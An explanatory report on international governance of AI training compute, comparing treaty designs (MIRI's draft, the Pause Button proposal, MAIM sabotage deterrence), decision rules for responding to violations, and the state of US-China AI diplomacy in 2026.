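Countries don't divide neatly into those that keep treaties and those that don't. China closed the factories that were using CFC-11, while the American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the President refuse a challenge inspection that may threaten national security. In both cases, what the government stood to gain from the prohibited activity seems to have mattered at least as much as its general respect for treaties. Courts, journalists and opposition parties do make it harder to hide a violation in an open society,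 although military secrecy limits what they can learn.

NIPP's argument is therefore a good reason to demand the same access for foreign inspectors in every country and to judge each government by how it responds to the violations they find. It is a weaker reason to reject a treaty, since strict governments would face the same disadvantage under any informal slowdown.

### How the Pause Button would divide the work

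*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button*, a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, separates governance, enforcement and verification. It applies all three to technical tools such as chip licenses and FLOP caps built into chips, to the tracking of chips and their users, and to regulations such as export controls and limits on chip production.

| Part | What it does | With a FLOP cap in the chip | Counterpart in MIRI's draft |
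|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Sets the rule | An authority chooses the number | The Council and the technical body set the thresholds |
| Enforcement | Makes people keep the rule | The chip stops at the cap | National law, sanctions, Protective Actions |
| Verification | Checks whether they kept it | Inspectors test whether the cap still works | Chip registers, on-site monitoring, challenge inspections |

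The two proposals differ most in when enforcement happens. In the MIRI draft, much of it follows a violation, when governments must decide under pressure. The Pause Button would have more of it happen earlier, when governments agree on the cap or refuse a license, so a treaty council would have less to decide during a crisis.

This advantage disappears at a site full of old chips without caps. The Pause Button would need a way to respond to the discovery of such a site, and MIRI's procedure for inspections and disputes is one candidate. The proposals could be combined, with hardware stopping ordinary violations and governments dealing with the rest.

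### Could the threat of sabotage replace a vote?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that governments can deter a rival from racing to superintelligence if they threaten to sabotage its effort. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state that built superintelligence alone might use it to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it. Both outcomes endanger other states, which would rather disrupt the project than wait. They could begin with spying and hidden cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then openly attack the power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data center. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from trying to build superintelligence alone. Hendrycks and his coauthors think the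 major powers are already roughly in this position. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear which actions would bring which response, build data centers away from cities, and make projects more transparent to one another.

In the earlier model of a violator's decision, sabotage raises s, the chance that detection stops the run in time, without needing the violator's cooperation or a vote. A treaty could make the threat of sabotage clearer by replacing "a bid for dominance", which is open to interpretation, with a definite limit of 10^24 FLOP per run. A monitoring platform could then supply evidence that someone had exceeded the limit.

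#### The danger of escalation

The country under attack may retaliate against the attacker's data centers or other targets. Under MIRI's draft, members would promise not to treat a justified Protective Action as a provocation. A government that had just been attacked would find that promise hard to keep, and a country outside the treaty would not have made it.

The legal basis is also doubtful. Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs." International lawyers disagree about whether this covers an attack that is about to happen, and a training run is further from being an attack than an approaching army is. A treaty among some states cannot resolve this disagreement, because Article 103 gives the Charter priority over other agreements.

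Milder attacks are less likely to start a war, but they may not deter anyone. Engineers could mistake hidden sabotage for a software fault, reload the last saved copy of the model and carry on. An open attack is a clearer warning, but it is more likely to provoke retaliation. It may also leave the attacker with less information, as happened when inspections were lost after the 2025 strikes on Iran.

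#### Attacking on a mistaken finding

Let q be the chance that the finding is correct, H the harm that the attacker expects from the completed run, e the chance that an attack prevents it, and C the cost of attacking, including retaliation. Attacking looks worthwhile when

qeH > C.

If H is 100, e is 0.5 and C is 20, the attacker needs q above 0.4. In the earlier screening example, the share of alarms that were real passed that level only after a third independent test, so this attacker would wait for that test.

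A government that feared superintelligence more might set H at 1,000. It would then attack whenever q was above 0.04, so it would act after the second test, when about three in four alarms are still false. Greater fear of AI thus makes the threat of sabotage more credible but also makes a mistaken attack more likely.

A government that is behind in AI might use a doubtful finding as an excuse to damage a lawful project. MIRI's draft treaty requires attackers to publish their reasons and lets the Council review every Protective Action afterwards. But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could veto any criticism of its own attack.

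### Four rules for deciding on a response

A treaty could depend less on one government's judgment by choosing a different decision rule. The table compares four possible rules for a council of five states, assuming that each state judges the evidence separately and is right 80% of the time, whether or not the violation is real. In the middle column, one of the five is the violator and always opposes a response.

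| Rule | Chance of a response to a violation by an outsider | Chance if a council member is the violator | Chance of a response to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five must agree to act | 33% | 0% | 0.03% |
| Any three can decide to act | 94% | 82% | 6% |
| A penalty follows unless all five cancel it | Over 99% | Over 99% | 67% |
| Any state can resume training by itself | Over 99% | Over 99% | 67% |

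Allied governments tend to vote together rather than judge separately, so a violator with two loyal allies on the council could prevent a majority whatever the evidence. Treaty writers still face the tradeoff in the numbers, because the rules most likely to lead to action after a real violation are also the most likely to lead to action after a mistaken finding.

#### Unanimous decision

Requiring everyone to agree gives strong protection against false alarms. It also makes a treaty easier to join, because no government risks being outvoted. But a powerful violator with a seat on the council can block action against itself. The rule works better against a country outside the treaty, which has no vote, although its allies may have one. Inspectors have no right to enter that country's data centers, however, so the evidence would have to come from satellites, spies and trade records.

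#### Majority vote

A treaty can let a majority of its members penalize a violator over its objections. In April 2021, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 87 to 15 to suspend some of Syria's rights because it had killed people with nerve agent and chlorine. Syria lost its vote in the treaty's organization and its right to hold office there, a modest penalty for those attacks.

A majority of small states could vote for sanctions on the United States or China, but they would have trouble carrying them out, and a great power might refuse to join a treaty that allowed such a vote. If the target is outside the treaty, the vote matters less than whether its trading partners are in the majority.

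#### Automatic penalties

A treaty could make penalties automatic, so that they start unless governments agree to stop them. The snapback rule for UN sanctions on Iran worked this way. The World Trade Organization similarly authorizes trade retaliation unless every member objects, including the one that won the case.

This takes away the violator's veto but makes false alarms a serious problem, so penalties should be reversible. A powerful state can also disable the body that makes the finding. Since 2019, the World Trade Organization's appeals court has been unable to hear cases because the United States blocked the appointment of judges. A government accused of breaking a compute limit could likewise withhold money or staff from the technical body.

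Automatic penalties can reach countries that have not joined the treaty if it restricts trade with them. The Montreal Protocol bans its members from trading the chemicals it controls with non-members. MIRI's draft treaty would normally deny non-members AI chips and the machines used to make them.

#### A right to resume training

Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one side of a two-country treaty commits a serious breach, the other can already suspend or end the treaty. No council has to meet first, so the threat is believable even against a great power. But a false alarm may end the pause before anyone finds the mistake.

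The right to abandon the agreement does little to stop an outsider. Members who used it would give up their own pause because of a project that might be years behind them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China paused, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. That would leave members time to try other measures first.

A treaty should require more evidence and agreement for measures that are harder to reverse. It could make extra inspections and a three-day halt automatic, since an innocent operator could bear those, but require a majority vote for sanctions. Members could keep the right to resume training if the council had confirmed a violation or the accused government had prevented it from checking.

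### Where diplomacy stands

No government has adopted a treaty of this kind. Scher and colleagues concede in the published version of their proposal that the political will for one does not yet exist. They imagine reaching one in stages, starting with joint declarations, then secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, and finally binding limits.

The United States and China have begun some of the early work. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. Official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe the dialogue as a way to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and promise another exchange by November.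 Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let either country promptly warn the other about a serious incident. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release. Such a channel could carry a finding from one capital to the other within minutes. The published descriptions include no duty to reply, no right to inspect and no penalty.

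Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, for about an hour (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In the Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The next day Trump announced plans for "joint guardrails," but gave no details of what they would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply them (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

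Bessent described one more specific result in an interview reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*: no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. No written statement released after the talks included this commitment, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It concerns the use of AI rather than its training. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

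The Shenzhen meeting produced no announced limit on training, no procedure for verifying one and no penalty for breaking one. "Joint guardrails" could later include all three, but Trump has also said, in remarks quoted by VOA, that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

Trump's power to deliver an agreement may be shrinking too. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, and an analyst quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* thinks this leaves him less room to keep his promises to Beijing. A formal treaty would need the support of two thirds of the Senate. A president can make some agreements without that vote, but a successor could abandon them more easily, and China would have to take that into account. Trump and Xi expect to meet next at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.
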